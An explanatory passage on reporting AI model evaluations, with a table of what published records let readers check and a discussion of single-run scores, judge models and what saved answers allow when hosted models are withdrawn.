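| Score and number of questions | A rough error bar for similar questions |
| Result of every trial | The variation between runs, and a paired comparison with another model |
| Full answers as well | Whether different scoring rules would change the result |
| Full inputs and settings as well | Whether a new run gives a similar score |

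A score of "74% on 198 questions" means 146 or 147 right answers if it comes from a single run. But a reader can't tell from the score whether there was only one run, whether failed requests counted as wrong, or what the model received before each question.

Even complete records don't guarantee that a test can be repeated, because companies withdraw hosted models. The National Fair Housing Alliance warns that this can also happen to a judge, the model that marks the answers, and recommends planning for a replacement. An evaluator who has saved the answers can have a new judge mark them and measure how much the change of judge affects the score. If the tested model is withdrawn, the evaluator can still rescore the saved answers but can't collect new ones.
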